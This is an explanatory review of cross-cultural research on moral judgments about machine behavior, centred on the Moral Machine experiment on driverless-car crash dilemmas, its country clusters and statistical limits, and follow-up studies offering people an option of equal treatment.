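# Cross-cultural evidence on moral judgments about machine behavior

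## What is compared when moral judgments are compared across cultures

Research on moral judgments about machine behavior covers what people think machines should do, whom they blame when a machine causes harm, and which jobs they would hand over to one. Psychologists gather these judgments with dilemmas and questionnaires, economists with games played for real money, and pollsters with surveys of whole populations. Other researchers read ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of how a society lives. Cross-cultural studies compare the judgments of different countries and peoples. Much of this work builds on older studies of how people judge each other.

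Suppose a driverless car's brakes have failed and it will kill either one pedestrian or five. Researchers ask people in two countries which it should be. (The Moral Machine, a website, collected answers to dilemmas of this kind from across the world.) If 90 percent of people in country A and 55 percent in country B want the car to spare the five, whether the countries agree depends on whether we compare the majority views or the sizes of the majorities. Both majorities favor sparing the five, so a carmaker could follow one rule that most people in each country accept. But 45 percent of people in country B would reject that rule, compared with 10 percent in country A.

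### Five things that two societies can share

Most people in country A favor the same option as most people in country B, so the two countries share a direction. This is weak agreement, since a bare majority in each country is enough.

An ordering ranks several cases by the share of respondents who favor the more popular option. Suppose the researchers add a choice between two pedestrians and one, and a choice between a child and an adult. In country A, 90 percent spare the five, 75 percent the two and 60 percent the child; in country B the figures are 55, 53 and 51. The two countries have the same ordering. A country C with figures of 90, 60 and 75 would have the same direction as country A in every case but a different ordering, because its respondents give the child's age more weight than one extra life.

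Strength is the size of the preference, and A and B clearly differ in it. The figure of 55 percent could mean that almost everyone in country B finds the choice close to a coin toss, or that two camps hold opposite views with complete conviction. A researcher cannot distinguish these populations with a single forced choice, a question that offers only two outcomes and no way to say that both should count equally.

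Societies can also share a structure of moral concerns, meaning that the same concerns tend to go together in each. For example, people who care a great deal about harm to strangers may also care a great deal about fairness, and respect for authority may be a separate concern or may rise and fall with loyalty to one's group. Two societies can have the same structure even if their levels of concern are very different, much as algebra and geometry marks may go together in two schools even if one school has far better marks.

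Finally, studies can compare the reasons behind people's judgments. One person might spare five people over a lone pedestrian because five deaths are worse than one, and another because the pedestrian was crossing against the light. If the pedestrian had been crossing legally, the second person might switch, but the first would not. Agreement on verdicts alone is therefore a poor guide to how people will judge the new cases that machines keep producing.

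No single method measures all five. Dilemma experiments are good for measuring direction and ordering and, with some care, strength, but they don't record reasons when participants only click on one of two pictures. Researchers usually study structure with questionnaires that have many items. Ethnographic records mostly show direction, meaning whether a society counts a kind of conduct as good or bad. Paid games attach a monetary cost to a preference, so they provide evidence of its strength, although the same gift of money may come from generosity or from fear of reproach. Opinion surveys provide direction and rough levels on single questions. To learn people's reasons, researchers have to ask for them and then read thousands of answers.

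### Who answers

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan objected that behavioral scientists routinely made claims about humans in general from samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Only about 12 percent of humanity lived in these societies, yet they supplied up to 80 percent of the people studied, and Henrich and colleagues found that their members were outliers on many measures. In his encyclopedia entry *WEIRD* (2024), Henrich reported that more than 90 percent of participants in experiments still came from the United States, Canada and a few countries of Western Europe. He also warned against dividing humanity into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, because knowing that two societies are both non-WEIRD tells us very little about what they have in common.

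Recruiting more widely solves only part of this problem. *Psychology’s WEIRD Problems* argues that the field's theories, methods and institutions are WEIRD, as well as its participants. For example, a questionnaire on moral judgments that American psychologists wrote around the concerns they recognize will measure those concerns anywhere in the world, but miss any others they didn't think of.

Comparisons also depend on who answers within each country. Researchers draw a representative sample by chance from the whole population, so they can estimate how far its answers are likely to differ from the population's. In a self-selected sample, people choose to take part, as visitors to the Moral Machine did, and they may be younger, better educated or fonder of technology than the population as a whole. Making a self-selected sample larger reduces random error but does not remove this bias.

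One survey experiment offers a rough check on how much unrepresentative samples distort comparisons between countries. *Item comparability in cross-national surveys* (Behr, Braun and colleagues, 2014) reports on 3,695 people in Canada, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Spain and the United States. They were drawn from standing web panels with quotas for gender, age and education, and the researchers called the sample balanced but not representative. One question asked how important it is, on a scale from one to seven, that citizens may engage in civil disobedience when they oppose what the government does. The International Social Survey Program, a long-running series of general population surveys, had asked the same question in these countries in 2004. The order of the countries was nearly the same in both surveys, with Canada, Denmark and the United States at the bottom and Hungary at or near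 the top. But scores rose from 3.8 to 4.3 in Canada, from 4.0 to 4.5 in the United States, and from 5.5 to 5.9 in Hungary. The surveys were seven years apart, so sampling may not be the only cause of the change. Still, the result is a reason to trust the order of countries in such data more than the exact numbers.

Comparing country averages can also lead to the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only among group averages. Suppose that 30 percent of adults drive in country D and 70 percent in country E, and that 34 percent of adults in D and 66 percent in E want a driverless car to protect pedestrians before its passengers. The country with more drivers shows more concern for pedestrians, yet drivers in both countries could care less about pedestrians than non-drivers do. This would be the case if 20 percent of drivers and 40 percent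 of non-drivers in D favored pedestrians, and 60 percent of drivers and 80 percent of non-drivers in E did. Similarly, a correlation between national wealth and national moral preferences is evidence about nations, but it does not show whether richer people within a nation lean the same way.

### Whether everyone answered the same question

*Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) examines how Chinese and Western people use the word "immoral". About 600 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China completed a sentence about a "really immoral" person with examples of what that person does. The Chinese version used the expression *bu daode* or a close variant, and this translation is well supported. Of 16 bilingual students asked to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*, and another 31 bilingual students all chose it over a word closer to "evil".

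Killing was among the ten most frequent examples in both Western samples and almost absent from the Chinese ones, while spitting on the street showed the reverse pattern. The students wrote down what the word brought to mind, so this difference doesn't show that Chinese students think killing is acceptable. *Bu daode* seems to bring to mind uncivilized conduct, while "immoral" brings to mind serious harm. In a survey on whether it is "immoral" for a robot to interrupt an old man, a higher score in Chinese than in English could mean that Chinese respondents are stricter with robots, or only that rudeness fits the Chinese word better.

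The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because students in Hong Kong answered the same Chinese question as those on the mainland, but their lists correlated with the Western ones. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's bicultural heritage. Both the word and the culture therefore matter, and asking a single question in two languages cannot separate their effects.

With several questions about the same thing, statisticians can do better. They test for measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard model, in which a person's answer to an item is

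answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

Nobody can observe an attitude such as respect for authority directly, so a survey might measure it with three items on how important it is to obey one's parents, one's boss and the police. An item's loading is how steeply answers to it rise as the attitude gets stronger, and its intercept is the level those answers start from. The test then has three steps.

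1. Same structure (configural invariance). In every country the three items belong together as signs of one attitude. This alone does not permit any comparison of numbers.
2. Same loadings (metric invariance). A given rise in respect for authority raises the answer to each item equally everywhere. The condition fails if, in one country, people obey the police out of fear whatever they think of authority, so that the police item barely tracks the attitude. Where it holds, researchers may compare relationships, for instance whether respect for authority rises as steeply with age in Germany as in the United States.
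3. Same intercepts (scalar invariance). People with the same attitude give the same answer on average, whichever country they live in. Only now may researchers compare country averages.

The last step matters because two countries with the same average attitude can still score differently on an item. Suppose the average attitude is 3 and the loading is 1 in both countries, but the intercept of the police item is 2 in one and 3 in the other, where heavy fines for disobeying an officer lead everybody to rate the item a point higher. The item then averages 5 in the first country and 6 in the second, and a reader of the table would wrongly conclude that the second country is more obedient.

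Invariance means that if scores differ, the difference reflects the attitude being measured. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a review which found that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences test for invariance before comparing scores. Studies that do test for it tend to fail to establish equal intercepts, especially when they cover many countries, according to Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) in *Measurement Invariance*. Critics reply that requiring exact equality is too strict, and newer methods allow small differences that would not change any conclusion. That seems a fair reply when a test fails narrowly, but it does not justify ranking countries by average score without any test.

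A failed test also does not identify the cause of the failure. Meitinger and colleagues distinguish construct bias, where the concept itself differs between cultures, from method bias, where samples or survey modes differ, and item bias, where a particular question has unintended associations in some cultures. The civil disobedience question looks like item bias. In the International Social Survey Program, all six countries averaged between 6.2 and 6.6 across five other democratic rights. On civil disobedience, Canada, Denmark and the United States scored between 3.8 and 4.1, while Germany, Hungary and Spain scored between 5.0 and 5.5. If all six items measured one attitude with equal loadings and intercepts, countries with similar averages on the other five should also have similar scores on civil disobedience.

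To find the cause, Behr and colleagues asked half of their respondents what they associated with "civil disobedience" and asked the other half to explain the rating they had chosen. Americans and Canadians mentioned violence and destruction, such as rioting and looting, far more often than anyone else. Between 11.6 and 18.0 percent of Germans, Hungarians and Spaniards complained that politicians ignore voters, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 percent of respondents in the other three countries. The gap in ratings is thus partly due to differences in what the term means to respondents and partly to differences in political experience. Neither explanation fits Denmark very well. Danes rated civil disobedience low, though they mentioned violence far less often than North Americans did. They often linked it to breaking the law, but so did Spaniards, who rated it high.

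None of these tests can be run on a single dilemma. A study that asks only for a choice between one pedestrian and five has no second item to compare the answers with, so researchers may mistake a difference in how people understood the question for a difference in values.

### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

If the question means the same thing everywhere and country averages differ, researchers can compare the size of those differences with the disagreements among people within a country. The usual measure is the between-country share of variance, the proportion of the total variance in responses that is due to differences between countries.

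For yes/no answers the calculation takes place on the log-odds scale, where a proportion p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). A proportion of 50 percent sits at zero. Statisticians picture a continuous inclination behind each person's yes or no, and in the standard model these inclinations vary within a country with a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If v is the variance between countries, the share is

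v / (v + 3.29).

Suppose the variance between countries, v, is 0.21. Its share of the total variance is 0.21 / 3.50, or only 6 percent, but countries can still differ substantially. The standard deviation between countries is the square root of 0.21, about 0.46, and on the log-odds scale 0.46 above and below zero correspond to 61 and 39 percent. If the world average is 50 percent, these are the levels of support for the car's rule in countries one standard deviation above and below it, so the two countries have clear majorities on opposite sides. If countries follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them are even further from the average. Even a share of 50 percent, which would be very large for opinion data, would put the two countries at 86 and 14 percent, so both would still have dissenters.

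Differences between countries can account for a small share of the variation in judgments even when national averages are clearly different. Two people from the country at 61 percent will disagree slightly less than half the time, while one person from that country and one from the country at 39 percent will disagree slightly more than half the time. Nationality is therefore a poor predictor of an individual's judgment. But the difference between 61 and 39 percent matters to a legislature choosing one rule for all the cars in its country, because it changes which rule has majority support. The variation within countries also includes careless answers and passing moods, which largely cancel out in national averages, so the small share somewhat understates how much countries differ in settled opinion.

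The same thing happens with answers on a rating scale. In Behr and colleagues' web surveys, national averages for civil disobedience ranged from 4.3 to 5.9 on the seven-point scale. Among the respondents who explained their ratings, country accounted for 12 percent of the variance. When the researchers added the explanations to the model, country alone accounted for about 6 percent.

All of these measures describe what people judge to be right, not what is right. Even if representative samples in every country answered a question that meant the same everywhere, and strongly preferred for the same reasons that the car spare the larger group, that would be a fact about human opinion. Concluding that the car ought to spare the larger group requires another premise, which a survey cannot establish. That premise might be that judgments people reach independently in very different societies are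 probably correct, or that a machine acting among the public should follow rules the public accepts. The choice makes a practical difference when one country dissents. Under the first premise, the dissent needs explaining, while under the second, that country's majority settles what cars should do there.

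## The Moral Machine experiment and its three country clusters

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine website in English, and over the following winter they added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed the 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made up to December 2017. About 2.3 million people took part, making around 17 decisions each on average.

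### What visitors saw

The main part of the site (another part posed classic trolley dilemmas) gave visitors 13 dilemmas per session about a car whose brakes had failed. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors saw the outcomes as pictures and could press a button to read a description.

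Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested six attributes of the potential victims, with two dilemmas each for species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. An age dilemma might set two boys against two men, but never against five women. In a number dilemma, the larger group had the same characters as the smaller one, plus additional ones. The remaining dilemma drew all its characters at random.

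Three more attributes varied: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The nine attributes together allow about 26 million different dilemmas. Thirteen answers are far too few to show how one person weighs nine attributes, but because the program assigned the attributes at random, Awad and colleagues could pool everyone's answers and estimate the average effect of each attribute. To keep the task manageable, they assumed certainty about who everyone was and who would die, though no real car can determine either with certainty.

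The sample is self-selected. Most people who filled in an optional survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues argue that these people resemble the likely first buyers of driverless cars, but a law about crashes also has to protect pedestrians who will never buy one.

In the paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues checked how much the imbalance matters by reweighting the American survey respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The five strongest preferences kept their order and changed little. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed its direction or rank. The check assumes that people who visited the site think like demographically similar people who didn't, for example that young women who visited think like young women who didn't. The researchers ran it only for the United States,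 so it is little evidence about comparisons between countries, since the kind of person who finds such a website may differ between Norway and Pakistan.

### How to read an AMCE

For each attribute the paper reports an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that a group survives when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age it is

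AMCE = average over settings of [P(group survives if younger) − P(group survives if older)],

where a setting is a combination of the other attributes, such as pedestrians who are crossing legally and whom the car can spare by swerving. The worldwide figure for age is 0.49.

An invented example shows how such a figure is calculated. In half of the age dilemmas, the car spares the younger group by staying on course, and respondents choose this 77.5 percent of the time. In the other half, the car has to swerve to spare the younger group, and respondents choose this 71.5 percent of the time. Overall, the younger group survives in 74.5 percent of the dilemmas and the older group in 25.5 percent, a difference of 49 percentage points, or 0.49.

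The same answers also give the effect of staying on course. Respondents keep the car on course in 77.5 percent of the first half and 28.5 percent of the second, or 53 percent overall, and make it swerve in the other 47 percent. The AMCE for staying on course is the difference between these two shares, 0.06. The published figure is also 0.06, but it comes from dilemmas of every kind.

An AMCE of 0.49 does not mean that 49 percent of people favor the young. In a straight contest of young against old,

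P(younger group survives) = (1 + AMCE) / 2 = (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745.

This conversion assumes that every dilemma behind the figure sets a younger group against an older one, so that exactly one group survives and the two probabilities add up to one. The dilemmas in the main analysis met this condition. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas between groups of the same kind but left them out of the main results. They expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. The figure for age would then fall to about 0.25, even if people's judgments stayed the same.

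"Young" here means "younger". Adults faced children in some dilemmas and elderly people in others, so the same man counts as old in the first case and young in the second. The size of the effect also depends on how the dilemmas are set up. In the random dilemmas, where a single character might face a mixed group, replacing an adult with a girl raised the chance of survival by 0.15. The figure of 0.49 therefore applies to this set of dilemmas, and a study using a different set could find a different number among people with the same views.

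Estimating an AMCE also requires that answers do not depend on a dilemma's position in the session or on which outcome is on the left of the screen. Awad and colleagues compared the estimates for all 13 positions and for both sides of the screen, and found only small differences.

### Worldwide preferences and the German rules

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the younger over the older. Respondents moderately preferred sparing pedestrians who crossed legally over those who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues describe weaker but clear preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians over passengers were weaker still.

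The paper also ranks individual characters by how often respondents spared them when each one appeared alone on one side. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman rank highest. Near the bottom, the criminal ranks below the dog and just above the cat, despite the general preference for humans over pets. Anyone using these public data to set an AI system's values would have to decide whether to keep that result.

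The "worldwide" averages give each decision equal weight, so countries with more visitors have more influence. One country supplied 448,125 respondents, nearly a fifth of the total. Giving all countries equal weight would make Luxembourg count as much as China, and weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. According to the supplement, all three options are open to criticism.

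Awad and colleagues compare the results with the rules that the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017, then the only official guidance on such choices. As they summarize it, rule 7 gives protecting human life priority over protecting animals, and their respondents clearly agree. Rule 9 leaves open whether manufacturers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save more, and the data suggest that most people would approve of this.

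Rule 9 also forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with respondents' strong preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues say that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and they predict a strong backlash when a driverless car kills a child in such a dilemma. They don't conclude that governments should follow the public on this.

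The experiment provides little support for that prediction. The site offered only forced choices, so even a respondent who agreed with the German rule had to pick either the child or the pensioner. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format produced the apparent preference for inequality. The site also had no question about what respondents would think of a government that disagreed with them. Whether the backlash would be a reason to change the rule is a philosophical question.

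### From 130 countries to three clusters

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents. The smallest sample had 101 people and the largest 448,125. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and standardized them:

z = (country's AMCE − average over countries) / standard deviation over countries.

Each country then has nine scores, which can be treated as a point in a space with nine dimensions. The distance between countries A and B is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance,

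d(A, B) = √[(z₁A − z₁B)² + (z₂A − z₂B)² + … + (z₉A − z₉B)²].

Ward's method uses these distances to group the countries. It starts with 130 clusters of one country each and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total spread within clusters, until only one is left. The mergers form a tree, and cutting it near the top gave the study's three country clusters.

The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, with a Scandinavian branch and a Commonwealth branch. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, China, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries, France, and some current and former French territories.

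The names of the three clusters are only approximate. The supplement also lists the members of nine smaller groups, made by cutting the same clustering tree more finely. Each group falls entirely within one of the three clusters, so the list can be used to work out which cluster a country belongs to. Vietnam, Tunisia and South Africa are in the same group as the United States and Britain, so they belong to the Western cluster. Hungary and the Czech Republic are grouped with France, and Turkey and the Philippines with Mexico and Argentina, so all four belong to the Southern cluster.

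The clusters differ most visibly on age and status. Eastern countries show a much weaker preference than the others for sparing younger and higher-status people, while Southern countries show a much stronger one. Southern countries also show a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. Western countries show a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course. All three clusters show the same weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and the same moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally.

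"The Moral Machine experiment" presents the clusters' profiles as average z-scores. A negative z-score means that a preference is weaker than in the average country, not that it is reversed. Suppose the average AMCE for age is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A country with an AMCE of 0.45 has a z-score of −1, but its respondents still spare the younger group 72.5 percent of the time.

In the supplement's plots, the countries' AMCEs for age run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means respondents spared the young 70 to 80 percent of the time when choosing directly between young and old. Even in the countries with the weakest preference, they chose the young more than twice as often as the old. The Eastern, Western and Southern clusters all favor the young and differ only in how strongly. The same holds for sparing humans over pets, where the AMCEs run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, or 65 to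 85 percent. The direction is less certain for sex, where the AMCEs for sparing women run from around zero to 0.3, and Awad and colleagues report a preference for women in nearly all countries.

Standardizing also gives all nine attributes the same influence on the clusters. The AMCE for staying on course varies only from about 0 to 0.09 across countries, much less than the AMCE for sparing humans over pets. After standardization, a gap of one standard deviation counts equally for both, so the clusters partly reflect differences too small to matter for any rule about cars. Standardizing is a reasonable way to look for cultural patterns, but it is poorly suited to finding out which countries would need different rules.

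### How well the three-way cut holds up

Ward's method produces a tree from any data, even if the countries form a continuum with no gaps. The three branches at the top are therefore not evidence of three distinct kinds of country. Awad and colleagues report several checks in the supplement, and these checks support the general pattern better than they support a division into exactly three clusters.

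Two of the checks use indices that measure how compact the clusters are and how far apart they lie. Ward's method did worse on the first index than K-means, which divides the countries into a fixed number of groups without building a tree. On the second index, average linkage, another way of building the tree, did best whenever there were fewer than ten clusters. So Ward's method was not the best choice on either index at three clusters. It did better on the second index with larger numbers of clusters, and unlike K-means it shows how smaller groups nest inside larger ones.

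Another check compares the clusters with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into cultural groups such as Protestant, Confucian and Latin American. Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters to match the nine cultural groups they used. About 59 percent of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. When the researchers matched each cluster to a different cultural group, the best matching fit 54 percent of countries. Both figures were far higher than in 1,000 random assignments of countries to clusters. This is good evidence that countries in the same cultural group tend to have similar preferences, though roughly two countries in five don't fit the pattern. The check does not test the division into three clusters.

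Language also doesn't seem to explain the clusters. When the researchers dropped every decision in which the visitor had opened the written description, the same three clusters appeared with minor changes, mostly among the countries with French ties. Spain is in the Western cluster, while most other Spanish-speaking countries are in the Southern one.

None of these checks deals with sampling error in small countries. The clustering treats every country alike, whether it had 101 respondents or 448,125. If 101 people each complete one session, they judge 202 age dilemmas. For an AMCE of 0.49 the standard error is then at least

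2 × √(0.745 × 0.255 / 202) ≈ 0.06,

so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.12 in each direction. That is wider than the whole range of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in which the countries lie. Chance alone could make a very small sample look Eastern or Southern on this attribute. A natural test would be to resample the respondents many times and count how often each country changes cluster, but the paper does not report one. Until someone does this, the contrast between, say, Japan and Latin America deserves more trust than the placement of any single small country.

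### What the differences between countries go along with

Awad and colleagues also asked which features of a country predict its preferences. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares the rank order of countries on two measures. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Feature of the country | Moral Machine result | ρ | Countries |
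|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States on all nine preferences | 0.49 | 72 |
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the younger | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
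| Women's health and survival compared with men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |

Cultural distance is calculated from answers to the World Values Survey. Individualism measures whether people see themselves mainly as individuals or as part of a group whose members look after each other. The index of women's health and survival combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which is a sign of how many families abort or kill girls.

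Each correlation has a plausible explanation. Collectivist cultures stress respect for elders, so their members may be less willing to sacrifice the old. People in countries with weak institutions see rules broken without punishment, so they may judge jaywalkers less harshly. Awad and colleagues also take the correlations as a sign that their data are sound despite the self-selected sample. The correlations are evidence against careless clicking, which would not line up with national income or inequality, but they could still come from a bias that varies with either one.

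The researchers do not claim to have found causes, for good reason. Countries that score high on one of these measures often score high on others, so it is hard to tell whether wealth, law or individualism matters. In the supplement, for example, sparing humans is correlated with both individualism (0.47) and rule of law (0.32). Rule of law is also correlated with sparing more lives (0.23), and negatively with sparing people of higher status (−0.30). The researchers report that their results hold up in regressions that control for several such factors, but regressions cannot control for unmeasured factors.

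Countries are not independent cases. Awad and colleagues compared each country's distance from the United States in Moral Machine answers with its genetic distance, measured using genes that indicate how long ago populations separated. The correlation was 0.58, higher than for cultural distance. Because these genes don't affect behavior, the correlation must reflect shared history, geography or later contact. Argentina and Uruguay may give similar answers because they have a common past, so counting them as two independent confirmations of a theory about individualism would overstate the evidence.

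The correlation between a country's inequality and its preference for sparing executives over homeless people may reflect who took part. According to the supplement, visitors probably had higher status than their compatriots, especially in unequal countries. Well-off visitors in those countries could have favored people like themselves, even if their poorer compatriots would have answered quite differently.

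The correlations are also modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law index is associated with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing people who cross legally. Awad and colleagues nevertheless say that this pattern limits how far other countries could adopt the German principle that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A ρ of 0.30 seems weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the three clusters favor people who cross legally to the same extent.

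### Differences between individuals

Awad and colleagues also studied differences between individuals, using optional survey answers from 492,921 people on age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. They compared contrasting groups, such as the most and least religious quarters of respondents, and found that all nine preferences had the same direction in every group. For example, both men and women spared female characters more often than male ones, though this preference was stronger among women.

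The paper seems to understate the effects of these traits, which it describes as small, by a factor of 100. It reports that men are 0.06 percent less inclined than women to spare female characters, and that each standard deviation increase in religiosity is associated with a 0.09 percent greater inclination to spare humans. But the regressions code each decision as 1 if the respondent chose the generally preferred option and 0 if not, so a coefficient of 0.06 means six percentage points.

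The sample size supports the same conclusion. Each of 492,921 people, about 70 percent of them men, answered two dilemmas about sex, so the gap between male and female respondents has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A true gap of 0.06 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error, yet the paper lists this gap among the most notable effects. The gaps are almost certainly six and nine percentage points.

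Across countries, the AMCEs for sparing women run from around zero to 0.3, which means that people choosing between a man and a woman would spare the woman 50 to 65 percent of the time. A six-point gap between male and female respondents is more than a third of that range. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation is not essential information for policymakers. That is fair if policymakers only need to know which option the majority favors, since no trait reversed a preference. But if they care how strongly people feel, sex and religiosity deserve attention alongside nationality.

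The comparison of groups also pools respondents from all countries. Older visitors as a whole favor sparing the younger, but a large share of them come from the few countries with the most visitors. The pooled results therefore don't show whether older people within a given country, such as Japan or Saudi Arabia, share this preference.

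## What changes when people are asked about driverless cars in other ways

Visitors to the Moral Machine were onlookers who knew exactly what would happen and had to choose who would die. Other researchers have given people the option of treating everyone equally, put them in the place of a passenger or a pedestrian, hurried them, or asked about small risks instead of certain deaths. Some of the original preferences held up under these changes, but others disappeared.

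### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 Americans and Britons through an online panel, in samples that roughly matched each population in age, sex and ethnicity, and excluded 647 who failed attention checks. They replaced the Moral Machine's dilemmas with eight questions, each about a single attribute. One asked whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. About half of the participants could choose only between those two answers, while the rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

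When forced to choose, 87.7 percent of participants saved the women, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when it was offered as a third option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The figure of 87.7 percent is far higher than in the Moral Machine, where no country's share went much above 65 percent. This is probably because the two groups in Bigman and Gray's question differed only in sex, so even someone with a slight preference for saving women could still choose to save them. A Moral Machine visitor with the same slight preference could decide on other grounds, such as whether the car had to swerve. The 87.7 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much people care about sex, and the 97.9 percent suggests that almost nobody wants this preference in a car's program.

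The phrase "treat equally" leaves out that somebody still dies. To test whether this wording made the option attractive, Bigman and Gray asked 843 other Americans the questions with a new third option: the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

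In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car based its decisions on the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether it had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent of participants. But they could not choose a car that favored children without also favoring executives. The result is therefore good evidence that people reject using these personal features together, but weaker evidence that they reject using age alone.

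### The reply and the slider data

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected to the wording because a car that treats the young and the old equally could just as accurately be said to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. They noted that when the wording changed between the first and second studies, the share of people choosing equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It fell from 77.3 to 61.1 percent on age, but by only about five points on sex. The wording may not explain all of this, because the second study used a convenience sample from a different panel and had no British participants.

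They also argued that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves by deciding each dilemma on its other attributes. If millions of people had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the data. This argument assumes that people apply the principle consistently, but someone can believe that a car should ignore age and still lean toward the child when a child is on the screen. Bigman and Gray use race as an example. A forced choice between black and white pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars on the road.

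The reply's best evidence comes from a part of the Moral Machine that the original paper left out. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users who thought their lives should count equally could set it to the midpoint. 585,531 users moved at least one slider. Their settings clearly favored humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. The midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course.

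Users' slider answers contradicted their dilemma choices on only one attribute, status. In the dilemmas they had spared higher-status characters more often, but on the sliders they mostly asked for equal treatment. For this attribute alone, Awad and colleagues accept Bigman and Gray's argument, suggesting that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on.

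However, the program set each slider's starting position to an estimate based on the user's own answers, so a user who had just spared several children found the age slider already tilted toward the young. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at users who had moved the slider. That check excludes people who never touched the slider, but it still includes people who moved it only slightly. Starting a random half of the users at the midpoint would have shown how much the starting position affected the results.

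### Equal treatment still needs a decision rule

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people want driverless cars to be impartial when they have to choose whom to hit. They take the concept of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration, here the victims' personal characteristics, has no influence on it. This rules out some ways of deciding but leaves open which of the others to use. A car that ignores sex, for example, still needs some way to choose between hitting a man and hitting a woman.

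The car could be impartial by staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Only the random choice gives both people the same chance in a given accident, since a car that stays on course kills whoever is in front of it. Sometimes one rule is not enough. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course kills one more person than necessary, and a rule to save the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, for example by having the car swerve and choose the direction at random.

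Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine questions to find out which impartial rules people like. Each question offered a choice between selecting a victim by age, status or sex and following one of three rules, which were staying on course, choosing at random and alternating. Participants chose the impartial rule 76.1 percent of the time when it was staying on course, 67.0 percent when it was choosing at random and 61.1 percent when it was alternating. Staying on course may have been chosen most often partly because some people dislike swerving to kill someone, whether or not they care about impartiality. The sample is small, and Paulo and colleagues do not name the country it came from.

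The table compares these answers with Bigman and Gray's second study and with the sliders.

| Attribute | Wanted the car to ignore it (Bigman and Gray) | Chose an impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | Slider result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% | Mostly equal |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not asked | Mostly equal |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Mostly equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favored the young |
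| Lawfulness | At most 46.9% | Not asked | Favored the law-abiding |

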